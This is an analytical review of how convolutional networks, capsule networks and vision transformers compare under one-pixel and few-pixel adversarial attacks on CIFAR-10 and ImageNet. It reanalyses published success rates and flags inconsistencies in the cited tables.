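Targeted attacks succeed least often on VGG16 when the images are altered but most often on it when they are original, even though fewer of its original images are breakable than Network in Network's. An attacker could push each broken VGG16 image into 1.67 wrong classes on average, compared with about 1.35 for the other two networks. VGG16 is therefore more robust than Network in Network if we count breakable images, but less robust if we count the wrong classes an attacker can choose.

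The order changes again under random search, with AllConv last on the altered images. The evaluation budgets of random search and differential evolution are unclear, because Su and colleagues report 80,000 evaluations for both searches, but nine targeted runs on one image could use 360,000.

### The same three designs with five pixels

In a follow-up, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2019), in *Attacking convolutional neural network using differential evolution*, attacked the same three designs with a budget of five pixels and 500 images per network. Their search minimises a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.25 on the probability of the correct class and 0.75 on the size of the colour changes, so it strongly prefers faint changes. They ran it with two values of the factor that scales each step of differential evolution:

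| Step factor | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71.86% | 72.30% | 56.49% |
| 0.5 | 72.29% | 70.63% | 61.28% |

Changing the step factor reverses the ranking of AllConv and Network in Network. The gap between them is no larger than the variation from changing the attack's settings on a single network. On AllConv, twelve settings gave success rates between 70.63% and 72.29%.

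VGG16 is clearly the hardest to attack in both rows, but the penalty on strong changes may have favoured it. In the one-pixel test on altered images, successful attacks changed each colour value by an average of 145 (out of 255) on VGG16, 133 on Network in Network and 123 on AllConv. If VGG16 needs stronger changes, the penalty protects it more than the others. The searches also used all 40,000 evaluations on average, and Su and colleagues expected longer searches to succeed more often. The table therefore shows only how robust the networks are to faint five-pixel changes found by a limited search.

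The difference between families can disappear at larger pixel budgets. The local search by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan succeeded on 97.89% of images against Network in Network with 33 pixels and 97.98% against VGG with 30, according to figures that Su and colleagues reproduce.

### Seven networks at four budgets

Kotyan and Vargas (2022), in *Adversarial robustness assessment*, made a broader comparison of seven networks, with budgets of 1, 3, 5 and 10 pixels. Two of the networks, LeNet and CapsNet, are new to this discussion. LeNet is a small convolutional network from the 1990s. CapsNet groups its units into capsules and uses an iterative procedure called dynamic routing to determine how strongly each capsule feeds those in the next layer.

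The attack uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and keeps reshaping the distribution around the best ones. It had 40,000 evaluations per image. Kotyan and Vargas also ran a dense attack with the same algorithm and L-infinity limits of 1, 3, 5 and 10 on the colour scale from 0 to 255. The table gives the success rates on 100 random images, in per cent:

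| Network | Clean accuracy | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | L-infinity 1 | L-infinity 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 95.12 | 11 | 55 | 75 | 94 | 15 | 100 |
| DenseNet | 94.54 | 9 | 43 | 66 | 78 | 23 | 74 |
| ResNet | 92.67 | 12 | 52 | 73 | 85 | 33 | 83 |
| Network in Network | 90.87 | 18 | 62 | 81 | 90 | 11 | 92 |
| AllConv | 88.46 | 11 | 31 | 57 | 77 | 9 | 75 |
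| CapsNet | 79.03 | 21 | 37 | 49 | 57 | 13 | 97 |
| LeNet | 73.57 | 58 | 86 | 94 | 99 | 44 | 100 |

These figures had already appeared in a preprint by Kotyan and Vargas (2019), *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, and the journal version left them unchanged.

The robustness ranking depends heavily on how many pixels the attack can change. With one pixel, the attack succeeds on 21% of images for CapsNet and 11% for WideResNet. With ten pixels, it succeeds on 57% for CapsNet and 94% for WideResNet. CapsNet rises from sixth place to first, while WideResNet falls from joint second to sixth. A study that tested only one of these pixel counts would miss this reversal.

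Such a crossing can happen because images differ in how many pixels must be changed to fool a given network. CapsNet seems to have a fair number of very fragile images and many very resistant ones, while most WideResNet images withstand a one-pixel change but are misclassified before ten pixels are changed. AllConv and WideResNet are a simpler example. The attack succeeds on 11% of images for both at one pixel, but their success rates differ by 17 percentage points at ten.

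The networks rank in yet another order under the dense attack. The ten-pixel attack has its lowest success rate on CapsNet, but the dense attack succeeds on 97% of CapsNet's images at an L-infinity limit of 10. DenseNet ranks first under the one-pixel attack and fifth under the smallest dense attack. ResNet's rates at ten pixels and at a limit of 10 differ by only two percentage points, yet about 17% of its images were vulnerable to just one of the two attacks. Similar success rates can therefore come from different sets of vulnerable images. For these reasons, Kotyan and Vargas argue that an evaluation needs both kinds of attack.

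### How far to trust the seven-network table

The CapsNet row does not come from the same search as the ResNet row. Before the main experiment, Kotyan and Vargas tried both differential evolution and CMA-ES on these two networks, with equal numbers of evaluations:

| Network and search | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, differential evolution | 24% | 70% | 75% | 79% |
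| ResNet, CMA-ES | 12% | 52% | 73% | 85% |
| CapsNet, differential evolution | 21% | 37% | 49% | 57% |
| CapsNet, CMA-ES | 20% | 39% | 40% | 41% |

They describe the seven-network comparison as a CMA-ES experiment. Its ResNet row matches the CMA-ES results, but its CapsNet row repeats the differential evolution results. In this mixed table, ResNet looks more robust than CapsNet at one pixel and less robust from three pixels on. If we use differential evolution for both, CapsNet is more robust at every pixel budget. If we use CMA-ES for both, the ranking still reverses as the budget grows, and CapsNet's lead at ten pixels increases from 28 points to 44.

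Both searches also missed many adversarial images. With one pixel, differential evolution fooled ResNet on twice as many images as CMA-ES did, so the low one-pixel figures for the other networks may be underestimates too. On CapsNet, CMA-ES's success rate barely rose between three and ten pixels, while differential evolution's rose 20 percentage points. The clearest evidence comes from a ResNet trained on preprocessed images, where the measured success rate fell from 16% with one pixel to 12% with three, even though a three-pixel attack can reproduce any successful one-pixel attack.

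Kotyan and Vargas repeated the few-pixel attacks on a different set of images, and the one-pixel rates rose on every network. The rate went from 11% to 20% for WideResNet, from 9% to 20% for DenseNet and from 12% to 29% for ResNet. They describe the differences between their tables as slight, which is fair at ten pixels, where no rate moved by more than six points, but less so at one pixel, where the rates for several networks roughly doubled.

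This repetition reproduces part of the ranking. LeNet is again by far the weakest at one pixel, with an attack success rate of 61%. CapsNet is again worse than WideResNet at one pixel (29% against 20%) and better at ten (63% against 91%). The order of the middle networks at one pixel changes. ResNet, previously within three points of the best network, now ties with CapsNet for fifth place. Sampling error could account for such shifts, because each success rate is measured on only 100 images.

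Kotyan and Vargas also summarise each network by the area under a curve over budgets of up to 127 pixels. A larger area means that more images withstand attacks with larger budgets. For 100 images, the area divided by 100 is roughly the average number of pixels needed to fool the network on an image. The areas are 2,493 for CapsNet, 1,123.5 for AllConv, 989.5 for DenseNet, 674 for ResNet, 528 for Network in Network, 425 for WideResNet and 137.5 for LeNet.

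CapsNet's large lead comes mostly from twelve images that the attack could not break even with 127 pixels. These contribute about 1,500 to the total. The other 88 images average about 11 pixels each, almost the same as AllConv's average. We can't tell whether the twelve images are resistant, because a candidate with 127 pixels consists of 635 numbers, and 40,000 evaluations are few for a search of that size.

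### ResNet and VGG under one recipe

Neither of these groups compared a VGG with a ResNet. Ponponi, Scardapane and Uncini (2022) made this comparison in *Pixle* while testing a new attack, and their experiment has two advantages. They trained both networks with the same optimiser, learning rate, momentum and augmentation, and they attacked 1,000 correctly classified images per network, 100 from each class.

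The baseline attack was differential evolution with five pixels, which succeeded on 64.7% of images for the ResNet and 84.5% for VGG11. The ResNet is labelled "ResNet18" in the results table but "ResNet20" in the description of the training. These are normally quite different networks, since the 20-layer design for CIFAR-10 is much narrower than the 18-layer one. The paper does not report clean accuracy, so we cannot convert the success rates to robust accuracy.

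The baseline search was also small, with a population of 100 and 50 generations. It used about 5,100 queries per image, an eighth of what Su and colleagues allowed. The gap could therefore partly reflect how quickly the search finds harmful pixels on each network.

Results from Pixle, the new attack, suggest caution for the same reason. Pixle overwrites pixels with copies of other pixels from the same image and keeps the replacement that most reduces the probability of the correct class. It has no fixed pixel budget and continues until the network misclassifies the image or the attack runs out of steps. When it copied one pixel at a time, it succeeded on 100% of images against the ResNet, changing 6.9 pixels on average, and on 99.1% against VGG11, changing 7.3. By that measure, VGG11 is no easier to attack. When it copied larger patches, it changed an average of 26.8 pixels on the ResNet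 and 20.1 on VGG11, so VGG11 is again the weaker network by this measure.

However, the averages for single copies may hide a difference between the two networks. The standard deviation is 13.6 pixels for VGG11 and 6.1 for the ResNet, so a few very resistant images could be raising VGG11's average while most of its images need fewer changes than the ResNet's.

Césaire and colleagues, whose tests also included a strong gradient attack, likewise found that a ResNet-18 took more changes to fool than a VGG-19. Because two groups found a ResNet more robust than a VGG on CIFAR-10, this is one of the better-supported differences between families. But each group trained its own networks, and in both studies the VGG and the ResNet differ in more than skip connections.

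### Later one-pixel studies

Later work has concentrated on faster attacks. One approach is exhaustive search, which works best on simple images. A greyscale digit from the MNIST benchmark has 28×28 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are 199,920 ways to change one pixel. A computer can try them all and find every one-pixel change that fools the network. A CIFAR-10 image allows about 17 billion one-pixel changes, so a search there has to restrict the colours it tries and can miss some adversarial images.

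Morshed and colleagues' review describes another approach, OPPSLA, which searches for a short attack program by filling in the conditions of a fixed outline, or sketch. The finished program then guides the choice of pixels on new images. According to the review, this takes about a third of the queries that earlier attacks need, and programs made for a VGG-16 also work on a ResNet18. If so, the locations of weak pixels in the two families follow some of the same patterns.

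Individual adversarial images seem to transfer between networks less well. Kotyan and Vargas found that few-pixel images made for one network fooled the others less often than images from most dense attacks did. They suggest that the harmful positions depend more on the particular network. The two findings are compatible because a program transfers a way of searching rather than the exact pixel and colour fixed in an adversarial image.

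A third attack, RISOPA, climbs the gradient of the network's confidence instead of evolving a population. According to the review, it runs up to 57 times as fast as differential evolution, with similar success rates on networks that include ResNet and DenseNet. Faster attacks make larger samples practical, and small samples were a main weakness of the early comparisons. But speed alone doesn't make the networks comparable, and these studies were designed to improve attacks rather than to isolate the effect of an architectural feature.

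### What the 2026 review makes of the field

Morshed and colleagues call the literature "methodologically uneven". They rate 28 of the 32 studies they reviewed as reproducible, but count only two with full code repositories and four with highly diverse datasets. Most studies report a success rate, but few report running time or query counts. They warn against comparing success rates directly across studies, because datasets, networks, attack goals and settings all vary. They also found no study that measured whether vision transformers, which process images as patches, resist one-pixel attacks better than convolutional networks do.

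The review reports that early one-pixel attacks reached 68% success on CIFAR-10, without the conditions behind that figure. It is the average for the three networks on Kaggle's altered images. The average on the original images is about 30%.

Its remarks on architecture are also mixed. It says in one place that small networks such as LeNet are highly sensitive and deeper residual or dense networks are partly resilient, but in another that deep architectures like VGG16 are particularly vulnerable. Both statements could be true of the networks tested, but together they don't support a general rule about depth.

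The review also lists a one-pixel experiment with 5,000 attacks on CIFAR-10, in which 58.68% succeeded on LeNet. Kotyan and Vargas measured similar rates of 58% and 61%, so LeNet's weakness is well established. LeNet differs from a ResNet in depth, width and accuracy as well as in connections, so the comparison does not justify the review's inference that residual connections reduce susceptibility.

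### Shared vulnerability and its causes

None of the tested families prevents few-pixel attacks. On every network in these studies, at least 9% of the tested images were misclassified after a change of one pixel, or a majority were misclassified after a change of five. This conclusion holds even if the searches were weak, because a weak search can only miss vulnerable images, and a single image that the network classified correctly before the change and incorrectly after it proves that the network is vulnerable.

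The evidence that the network family causes the differences is much weaker. AllConv and Network in Network appear in both the one-pixel study and the seven-network comparison. Attacks succeeded less often on AllConv in both of Su and colleagues' one-pixel tests with differential evolution, and at every budget and on both sets of images in Kotyan and Vargas's experiments. This is the most consistent ordering in the early literature, although it reversed under random search and in one of the two five-pixel settings.

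We still don't know what causes the gap between AllConv and Network in Network. According to the layer lists of Su and colleagues, their AllConv begins with 3×3 filters and 96 channels, and their Network in Network with 5×5 filters and 192 channels. A changed pixel therefore reaches 9 positions in AllConv's first feature map and 25 in Network in Network's. AllConv shrinks its feature maps with strided convolutions, while Network in Network uses pooling. The rate of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is 0.3 in AllConv and 0.5 in Network in Network. Any of these differences, alone or in combination, could explain the gap.

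Training can change the results as much as the choice of family does. Kotyan and Vargas also attacked a ResNet that had been adversarially trained with dense attacks. The one-pixel success rate was 22%, compared with 12% for the standard ResNet. That ten-point difference is slightly larger than the range across WideResNet, DenseNet, ResNet, Network in Network and AllConv, whose rates lie between 9% and 18%. None of these studies reports how much the success rate varies when the same design is trained several times, so even a gap that held up on new images could be due to the particular weights tested.

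A network's family does not reliably predict its robustness. WideResNet is a wider form of ResNet, yet the ten-pixel attack succeeds on 94% of its images, compared with 85% for ResNet. DenseNet, like both of these networks, gives later layers direct access to earlier outputs, but its rate is 78%, nearly the same as that of AllConv, which has no such connections.

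## Network families compared on larger images

The comparisons so far used networks built for the tiny images of CIFAR-10. Experiments on ImageNet's larger photographs can test whether the differences carry over, especially whether a VGG is easier to fool than a ResNet. But image size is a confound because it changes how much of the image k pixels cover, how much searching an attack requires, and often the network's first layers.

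### What changes with resolution

Fifty pixels are 4.9% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.1% of a 224×224 image. The larger image has 49 times as many pixels and about 285 million times as many sets of five pixels. If exactly one combination of pixel and corner colour would fool the network, 40,000 random attempts have a 99% chance of finding it on the CIFAR-10 image and a 9% chance on the larger one. Differential evolution's usual population of 400 candidates also covers the larger image less densely, with one candidate per 125 pixels instead of one per 2.6.

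The networks also change with the larger images. The ResNets that He and colleagues designed for CIFAR-10 begin with 3×3 filters at stride 1. Their ImageNet versions begin with 7×7 filters at stride 2, followed by max-pooling at stride 2, which together reduce the height and width of the map to a quarter before the first skip connection. A VGG on ImageNet applies two 3×3 layers at full resolution before any pooling. A difference between VGG and ResNet on ImageNet could therefore come from how the first layers process a changed pixel, before any skip connection.

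The size of an "ImageNet image" depends on the network. Césaire and colleagues used Inception-v3, which takes 299×299-pixel images, so 50 pixels are only 0.06% of the image.

### Harder to fool or harder to search

If an attack succeeds less often on larger images, the images may be harder to change, or the search may have stopped too early. Wang and colleagues varied the query budget of their GreedyPixel attack in a way that helps to tell these apart. In this experiment it was a dense attack, free to alter every pixel by up to 4/255, so the success rates do not measure few-pixel robustness. They do show what a query limit can do (in per cent):

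| Image size | 20,000 queries | 50,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 (CIFAR-10) | 100.0 | – | – | – |
| 64×64 (ImageNet) | 98.8 | 99.7 | 100.0 | – |
| 224×224 (ImageNet) | 60.0 | 89.2 | 98.1 | 99.9 |

GreedyPixel uses eight queries per pixel, so a budget of 20,000 queries covers only 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels in the largest images. At that budget, these images look far more robust than the others. With 400,000 queries, almost enough for one pass over the whole image, the attack fails on about one image in a thousand. The rows differ in network as well as image size, since the CIFAR-10 network is a WideResNet. Within the last row, only the query budget changes, and the larger budget raises the attack's success rate by 40 points.

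A query limit can also produce a ranking of families. With the same limit of 4/255 and 20,000 queries, GreedyPixel succeeded on 84.7% of images for VGG19-BN, 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 37.8% for ViT-Base-Patch16, a vision transformer. ("BN" is batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each channel.) When the attack could rank pixels by the target's own gradients and had no query limit, it succeeded on 100% of images for all three networks.

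Random searches such as Sparse-RS and gradient searches such as Sparse-PGD may cope differently with large images. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) reports results for ResNets adversarially trained with Sparse-PGD. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 39 points lower under Sparse-RS than under the better version of Sparse-PGD. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign benchmark, robust accuracy with 12 pixels was 43.2% under Sparse-RS and 96.0% under that version of Sparse-PGD, a gap of 53 points. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 200 pixels, the accuracies were 61.4% and 77.8%, a gap of 16 points. A plausible reason for the smaller gap on ImageNet is that random search has many more pixels to try, although the networks and pixel budgets also differed.

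### One pixel on ImageNet

Su and colleagues tried their one-pixel attack on AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. It succeeded on 17 of about 105 images (16.04%). They kept the search settings from CIFAR-10, although the images had about 50 times as many pixels. AlexNet's true vulnerability is therefore at least this high, and probably much higher.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, ran a one-pixel attack with identical settings on both benchmarks, with a VGG-16 in each. They attacked 500 images per network on CIFAR-10 and 420 on ImageNet:

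| Benchmark | Network | Clean accuracy | One-pixel success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AllConv | 85.71% | 12.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Network in Network | 86.55% | 21.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 85.65% | 43.40% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.52% | 11.19% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 71.50% | 3.81% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 75.90% | 3.57% |

On ImageNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 differ by a single image, 16 against 15, so the one-pixel test cannot separate these two families. On CIFAR-10, however, VGG-16 is by far the weakest of the three networks, although Su and colleagues had found it slightly more robust than Network in Network on the original test images.

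AlexNet's attack success rate is about three times that of the other two ImageNet networks, but this may reflect its low accuracy more than its design. Wang, Chen and colleagues treat the network's prediction before the attack as the true class, so an attack can count as a success even if the network had already misclassified the image. AlexNet misclassifies 43% of images and ResNet-50 24%. The successful attacks on AlexNet lowered confidence in the original class by only 11 percentage points on average, which can change the prediction only when another class already has similar confidence. A less accurate network probably has more of these near-ties.

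The same study shows signs of a limited search. On ResNet-50, successful attacks needed an average of 1.00 generation out of a permitted 100, so nearly all the successes came from the initial candidates or their first children. Either the other images have no harmful pixel, or the search converged without finding one. Trying all eight corner colours at every pixel, as CornerSearch does, would help to distinguish these explanations. Croce and colleagues ran CornerSearch on 100 ImageNet images, so the test is feasible.

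An attacker could shorten the search by starting with the object in the picture. When Wang, Chen and colleagues restricted the attack to the foreground, its success rate on the ImageNet VGG-16 stayed at 3.81%, but the rate fell to 1.43% when they restricted the attack to the background.

Larger images appear more robust when we count the pixels an attacker changes, but less robust when we count the share of the image changed. Changing one pixel fools VGG-16 eleven times as often on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, where an equal share of the image would be 49 pixels. With 50 pixels, Sparse-RS broke 97.6% of the images that an ImageNet VGG-16-BN had classified correctly. Those figures come from different attacks, but Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a single attack, BruSLe, which is black-box and has a fixed pixel budget. It succeeded on 98.7% of CIFAR-10 images for a WideResNet by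 changing 1% of the pixels, and on 98.0% of ImageNet images for a ResNet-50 by changing 0.1%. Neither count is therefore a neutral way to compare networks across the two benchmarks.

### Fifty pixels on VGG and ResNet

The most informative comparison on ImageNet comes from Croce and colleagues, who attacked a VGG-16-BN and a ResNet-50 with standard training. They ran seven attacks with a budget of 50 pixels. Two are versions of JSMA-CE, which follows the saliency-map idea of Papernot and colleagues. Two are versions of PGD0. One version of each uses the network's true gradients, and the other estimates them from queries. ADMM, a black-box attack, first looks for any successful change and then tries to reduce the number of pixels it alters. The table gives robust error on 500 images, except for CornerSearch, which ran on only 100:

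| Attack | VGG-16-BN | ResNet-50 | Gap in points | Images still correct (VGG, ResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 30.3% | 29.0% | 1.3 | about 348, 355 |
| JSMA-CE, true gradients | 42.6% | 39.6% | 3.0 | 287, 302 |
| JSMA-CE, estimated gradients | 49.6% | 44.8% | 4.8 | 252, 276 |
| PGD0, estimated gradients | 61.4% | 51.8% | 9.6 | 193, 241 |
| CornerSearch | 82.0% | 72.0% | 10.0 | 18, 28 (of 100) |
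| PGD0, true gradients | 87.0% | 81.2% | 5.8 | 65, 94 |
| Sparse-RS | 98.2% | 95.8% | 2.4 | 9, 21 |

VGG has the higher robust error in every row. The gap is widest in the middle of the table, because a weak attack breaks few images on either network and a very strong one leaves few surviving on either (the floor effect). From CornerSearch to Sparse-RS, the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2.4. Yet among the attacks on all 500 images, the ratio of ResNet-50's surviving images to VGG's rises steadily with the strength of the attack. ResNet-50 keeps 2% more images than VGG under the weakest attack and more than twice as many under Sparse-RS. Strong attacks therefore shrink the difference between the families when we measure it in percentage points, but enlarge it when we measure it as a ratio. The ratio for Sparse-RS is based on only 30 surviving images across both networks.

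Robust error includes clean errors, the mistakes a network makes without an attack. We can calculate these because Croce and colleagues also report success rates. PGD0 with estimated gradients succeeded on 49.1% of the images that VGG originally classified correctly, so the 193 surviving images were the other 50.9%. VGG must therefore have classified 379 of the 500 images correctly before the attack, a clean error of 24.2%. The same calculation gives 389 correct images for ResNet-50, a clean error of 22.2%.

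Clean mistakes explain almost none of the gap between VGG and ResNet-50 under Sparse-RS, even though the clean errors differ by 2.0 points and the robust errors by 2.4. If VGG had classified ten more images correctly, for a total of 389, Sparse-RS would probably have broken nearly all of them. At VGG's survival rate, 9.2 images would be left instead of 9, still far from ResNet-50's 21. Clean mistakes matter more when the attack is weak. Under JSMA-CE with true gradients, the same adjustment raises VGG's surviving images from 287 to about 295, which closes half of the gap to ResNet-50.

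When success rates approach 100%, networks can also be compared by the number of queries an attack needs. With 50 pixels, Sparse-RS needed a median of 88 queries on VGG and 150 on ResNet-50. The averages were 737 and 1,176, but failed attacks inflate them. If each failure counts as the full 10,000 queries, successful attacks averaged about 509 and 672. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS succeeded on every image for both networks, with a median of 25 queries on VGG and 49 on ResNet-50.

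A visible difference in success rates reappears when the attack is restricted in where it can change pixels. When all the changed pixels had to lie in one 20×20 square, a random search designed for patches succeeded on 87.8% of images for VGG and 79.5% for ResNet-50, with 10,000 queries. A white-box attack using the same kind of patch reached 98.3% and 82.2%. The random search did worse with 400 adjacent pixels than Sparse-RS did with 50 scattered ones.

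Targeted attacks complicate the picture. With 150 pixels, PGD0 with true gradients reached the chosen class on 62.8% of images for VGG and 67.8% for ResNet-50, which makes ResNet-50 the weaker network. Sparse-RS, with 100,000 queries, reached 98.2% and 95.6%, which makes VGG the weaker one. The same split appears with a budget of 150 colour values:

| Targeted attack, 150 colour values | VGG-16-BN | ResNet-50 |
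|---|---|---|
| FMN (gradients) | 73.0% | 79.8% |
| PDPGD (gradients) | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| Sparse-RS (random search) | 90.8% | 80.0% |

The gradients of ResNet-50 may guide an attack towards a chosen class better than those of VGG. Under the best attack on each network, VGG is slightly easier to fool with 150 pixels, and ResNet-50 is slightly easier to fool with 150 colour values. The rule that VGG is easier to fool therefore holds for untargeted attacks on these two networks, but not for targeted attacks in general.

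### Pixle on two image sizes

Ponponi and colleagues compared a ResNet50 and a VGG16 on ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64×64 pixels. They trained the TinyImageNet networks themselves and used publicly available weights for ImageNet. In each case they attacked 1,000 correctly classified images. The table shows their differential evolution baseline with five pixels, and Pixle when it copies one pixel at a time:

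| Benchmark and network | Baseline success | Pixle success | Pixle queries | Pixels changed by Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, ResNet50 | 21.0% | 96.8% | 754 | 15.3 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 31.9% | 99.6% | 242 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 47.7% | 94.5% | 1,417 | 28.9 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 31.9% | 95.6% | 1,194 | 24.4 |

On the baseline figures, VGG16 is weaker than ResNet50 on TinyImageNet and stronger on ImageNet, but this reversal is too doubtful to count as evidence about the two families. The two VGG16 figures are identical, which may be a copying error. The 47.7% for ResNet50 on ImageNet is also surprisingly high. It is more than twice the TinyImageNet figure, although ImageNet images have 12 times as many pixels and the attack used about 5,100 queries in both cases. It also exceeds the 38.0% that PGD0 with estimated gradients achieved on Croce and colleagues' ResNet-50,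 even though PGD0 had ten times the pixel budget.

The Pixle figures are also inconsistent. In each round Pixle tests up to 50 copies and keeps the best, so it should use about 50 queries for every pixel it changes. The ratio is between 45 and 50 for three of the four rows and for both CIFAR-10 networks, but only 13 for VGG16 on TinyImageNet. Either the query count for VGG16 is too low or the pixel count is too high, so we can't tell how many pixels Pixle needed to fool that network.

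The two ImageNet rows pass this check. Pixle succeeded slightly more often on VGG16 than on ResNet50 and changed fewer pixels on average (24.4 against 28.9). This agrees with the untargeted results for Sparse-RS, but the difference in pixels is small compared with the variation between images (standard deviations of 26.1 and 27.3). With larger patches, the pixel counts for ResNet50 on ImageNet are too high for the reported number of queries, so those results cannot show which network is more robust.

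### Newer networks

The convolutional networks in these ImageNet comparisons are all old designs, namely AlexNet (2012), VGG (2014) and ResNet (2015). None of the comparisons attacks a ResNeXt, RegNet, MobileNet or ConvNeXt under a limit on the number of changed pixels, and results for VGG and ResNet-50 are a poor guide to how these would fare. MobileNet, for instance, filters each channel separately before mixing the channels, so a changed pixel spreads through its layers differently.

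Wang and colleagues used ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional design that borrows features from vision transformers, only as a surrogate to rank pixels for GreedyPixel. A surrogate's ranking may suit some targets better than others. In the dense test on ResNet-50, the success rate was 60.0% with ConvNeXt's ranking, 57.6% with a ResNet-18's ranking, 54.9% with a random order and 86.1% with the target's own gradients.

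The same experiments include a comparison of VGG, ResNet and a vision transformer under a true pixel budget. BruSLe had 50 pixels and at most 20,000 queries for each of 1,000 images. GreedyPixel had the same query limit and could change each pixel by any amount, with no fixed pixel budget:

| Network | BruSLe success | BruSLe queries | GreedyPixel success | GreedyPixel queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
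| VGG19-BN | 99.3% | 391 | 99.9% | 477 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 913 | 99.9% | 980 |
| ViT-Base-Patch16 | 98.6% | 1,509 | 100.0% | 1,620 |

All three networks are almost completely vulnerable at 50 pixels, with success rates within 1.3 points of one another. The average number of queries differs more clearly, with VGG19-BN needing the fewest and the transformer the most. GreedyPixel uses eight queries per pixel, so we estimate that it visited an average of about 60 pixels for VGG19-BN, 120 for ResNet-50 and 200 for the transformer. These are upper bounds on the number of pixels it changed, because it leaves a pixel alone when no colour helps. Smaller budgets might reveal a difference in robustness that isn't visible at 50 pixels, where attacks on VGG19-BN and ResNet-50 already succeed nearly every time.

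## Depth and width varied within one family

Networks from one family share a basic design, so each step along a series such as ResNet-18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 changes far less than switching from VGG to ResNet. If few-pixel robustness rose or fell steadily along the series, depth would be a plausible cause, although the series does not isolate depth completely.

### What changes along a series

A ResNet for ImageNet has four stages, each with a smaller feature map than the one before. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 use basic blocks, which contain two 3×3 convolutions. The deeper versions use bottleneck blocks, in which a 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels, a 3×3 convolution processes them, and another 1×1 convolution increases their number again. Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) report the accuracies below in *From Attack to Defense*. They used public weights for ImageNet and trained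 the CIFAR networks themselves. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Network | Blocks per stage | Block type | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet top-5 accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | basic | 11.7 | 89.08% | 94.79% | 75.94% |
| ResNet-34 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | basic | 21.8 | 91.42% | 94.77% | 76.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | bottleneck | 25.6 | 92.86% | 95.30% | 76.96% |
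| ResNet-101 | 3, 4, 23, 3 | bottleneck | 44.5 | 93.55% | 94.99% | 76.22% |
| ResNet-152 | 3, 8, 36, 3 | bottleneck | 60.2 | 94.05% | 94.60% | 74.88% |

The step from ResNet-34 to ResNet-50 keeps the same number of blocks but changes their type, which adds one layer per block and makes the final feature map four times as wide. The other steps only add blocks, so they are cleaner tests of depth. ResNet-34 has 8 more basic blocks than ResNet-18, and the steps to 101 and 152 layers each add 17 bottleneck blocks, mostly in the third stage. Clean accuracy rises at every step on ImageNet, which makes it a confound there, but it hardly changes on CIFAR-10.

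VGG is useful for comparing depths because its parameter count barely changes with depth. But VGG-11 has one convolution before the first pooling layer and VGG-13 has two, so an altered pixel reaches 9 positions before pooling in VGG-11 and 25 in VGG-13. VGG-16 and VGG-19 add layers only in the last three of the five stages, so their early layers have the same structure as VGG-13's.

A width series has a similar complication, because WideResNet's widening factor multiplies the channels in every stage but leaves the first convolution at 16. Comparing WideResNets of different widths therefore doesn't test the width of the first layer to process the altered pixel.

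### The closest few-pixel evidence

A literature search found no study that ran an optimised few-pixel attack on three or more depths of one family, or on a comparable series of widths. The closest evidence comes from two ImageNet networks, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, which Hadi Salman and colleagues adversarially trained with dense L-infinity attacks. Because both come from one project, their training recipes should be more alike than those of networks from different groups.

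*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* attacks both networks on the same 1,000 validation images, with 10,000 iterations or queries per attack. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. In the last row, an image counts as broken if any of the attacks above succeeded.

| Attack | ResNet-18, 20 pixels | ResNet-50, 20 pixels | ResNet-18, 50 pixels | ResNet-50, 50 pixels | ResNet-18, 100 pixels | ResNet-50, 100 pixels |
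|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 14.4 | 27.2 | 5.3 | 10.5 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 19.7 | 33.1 | 7.6 | 16.2 | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| Sparse-RS | 12.7 | 19.8 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| GRS | 10.5 | 20.3 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| All combined | 9.5 | 16.9 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

ResNet-50 is the more robust network in every row and at every budget, but the size of its lead depends on the attack. At 20 pixels, it leads by 12.8 points under projected Sparse-PGD and by 7.4 points when all the attacks are combined. At 50 pixels, the weaker GreedyPixel attack exaggerates the lead, putting it at 15.1 points (34.1% against 19.0%), compared with 2.9 points under the combined attacks.

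The ResNet-50 leads partly because its clean accuracy is higher. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) reports clean accuracies of 52.9% for the ResNet-18 and 64.0% for the ResNet-50. Dividing each model's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy, about 18% of the ResNet-18's correct answers survive 20 changed pixels, compared with 26% for the ResNet-50. These rates are approximate because the clean accuracies come from a different set of images. That mismatch can't account for the gap, though, because the ResNet-50's clean accuracy on the attacked images would have to be about 94% for the two rates to be equal.

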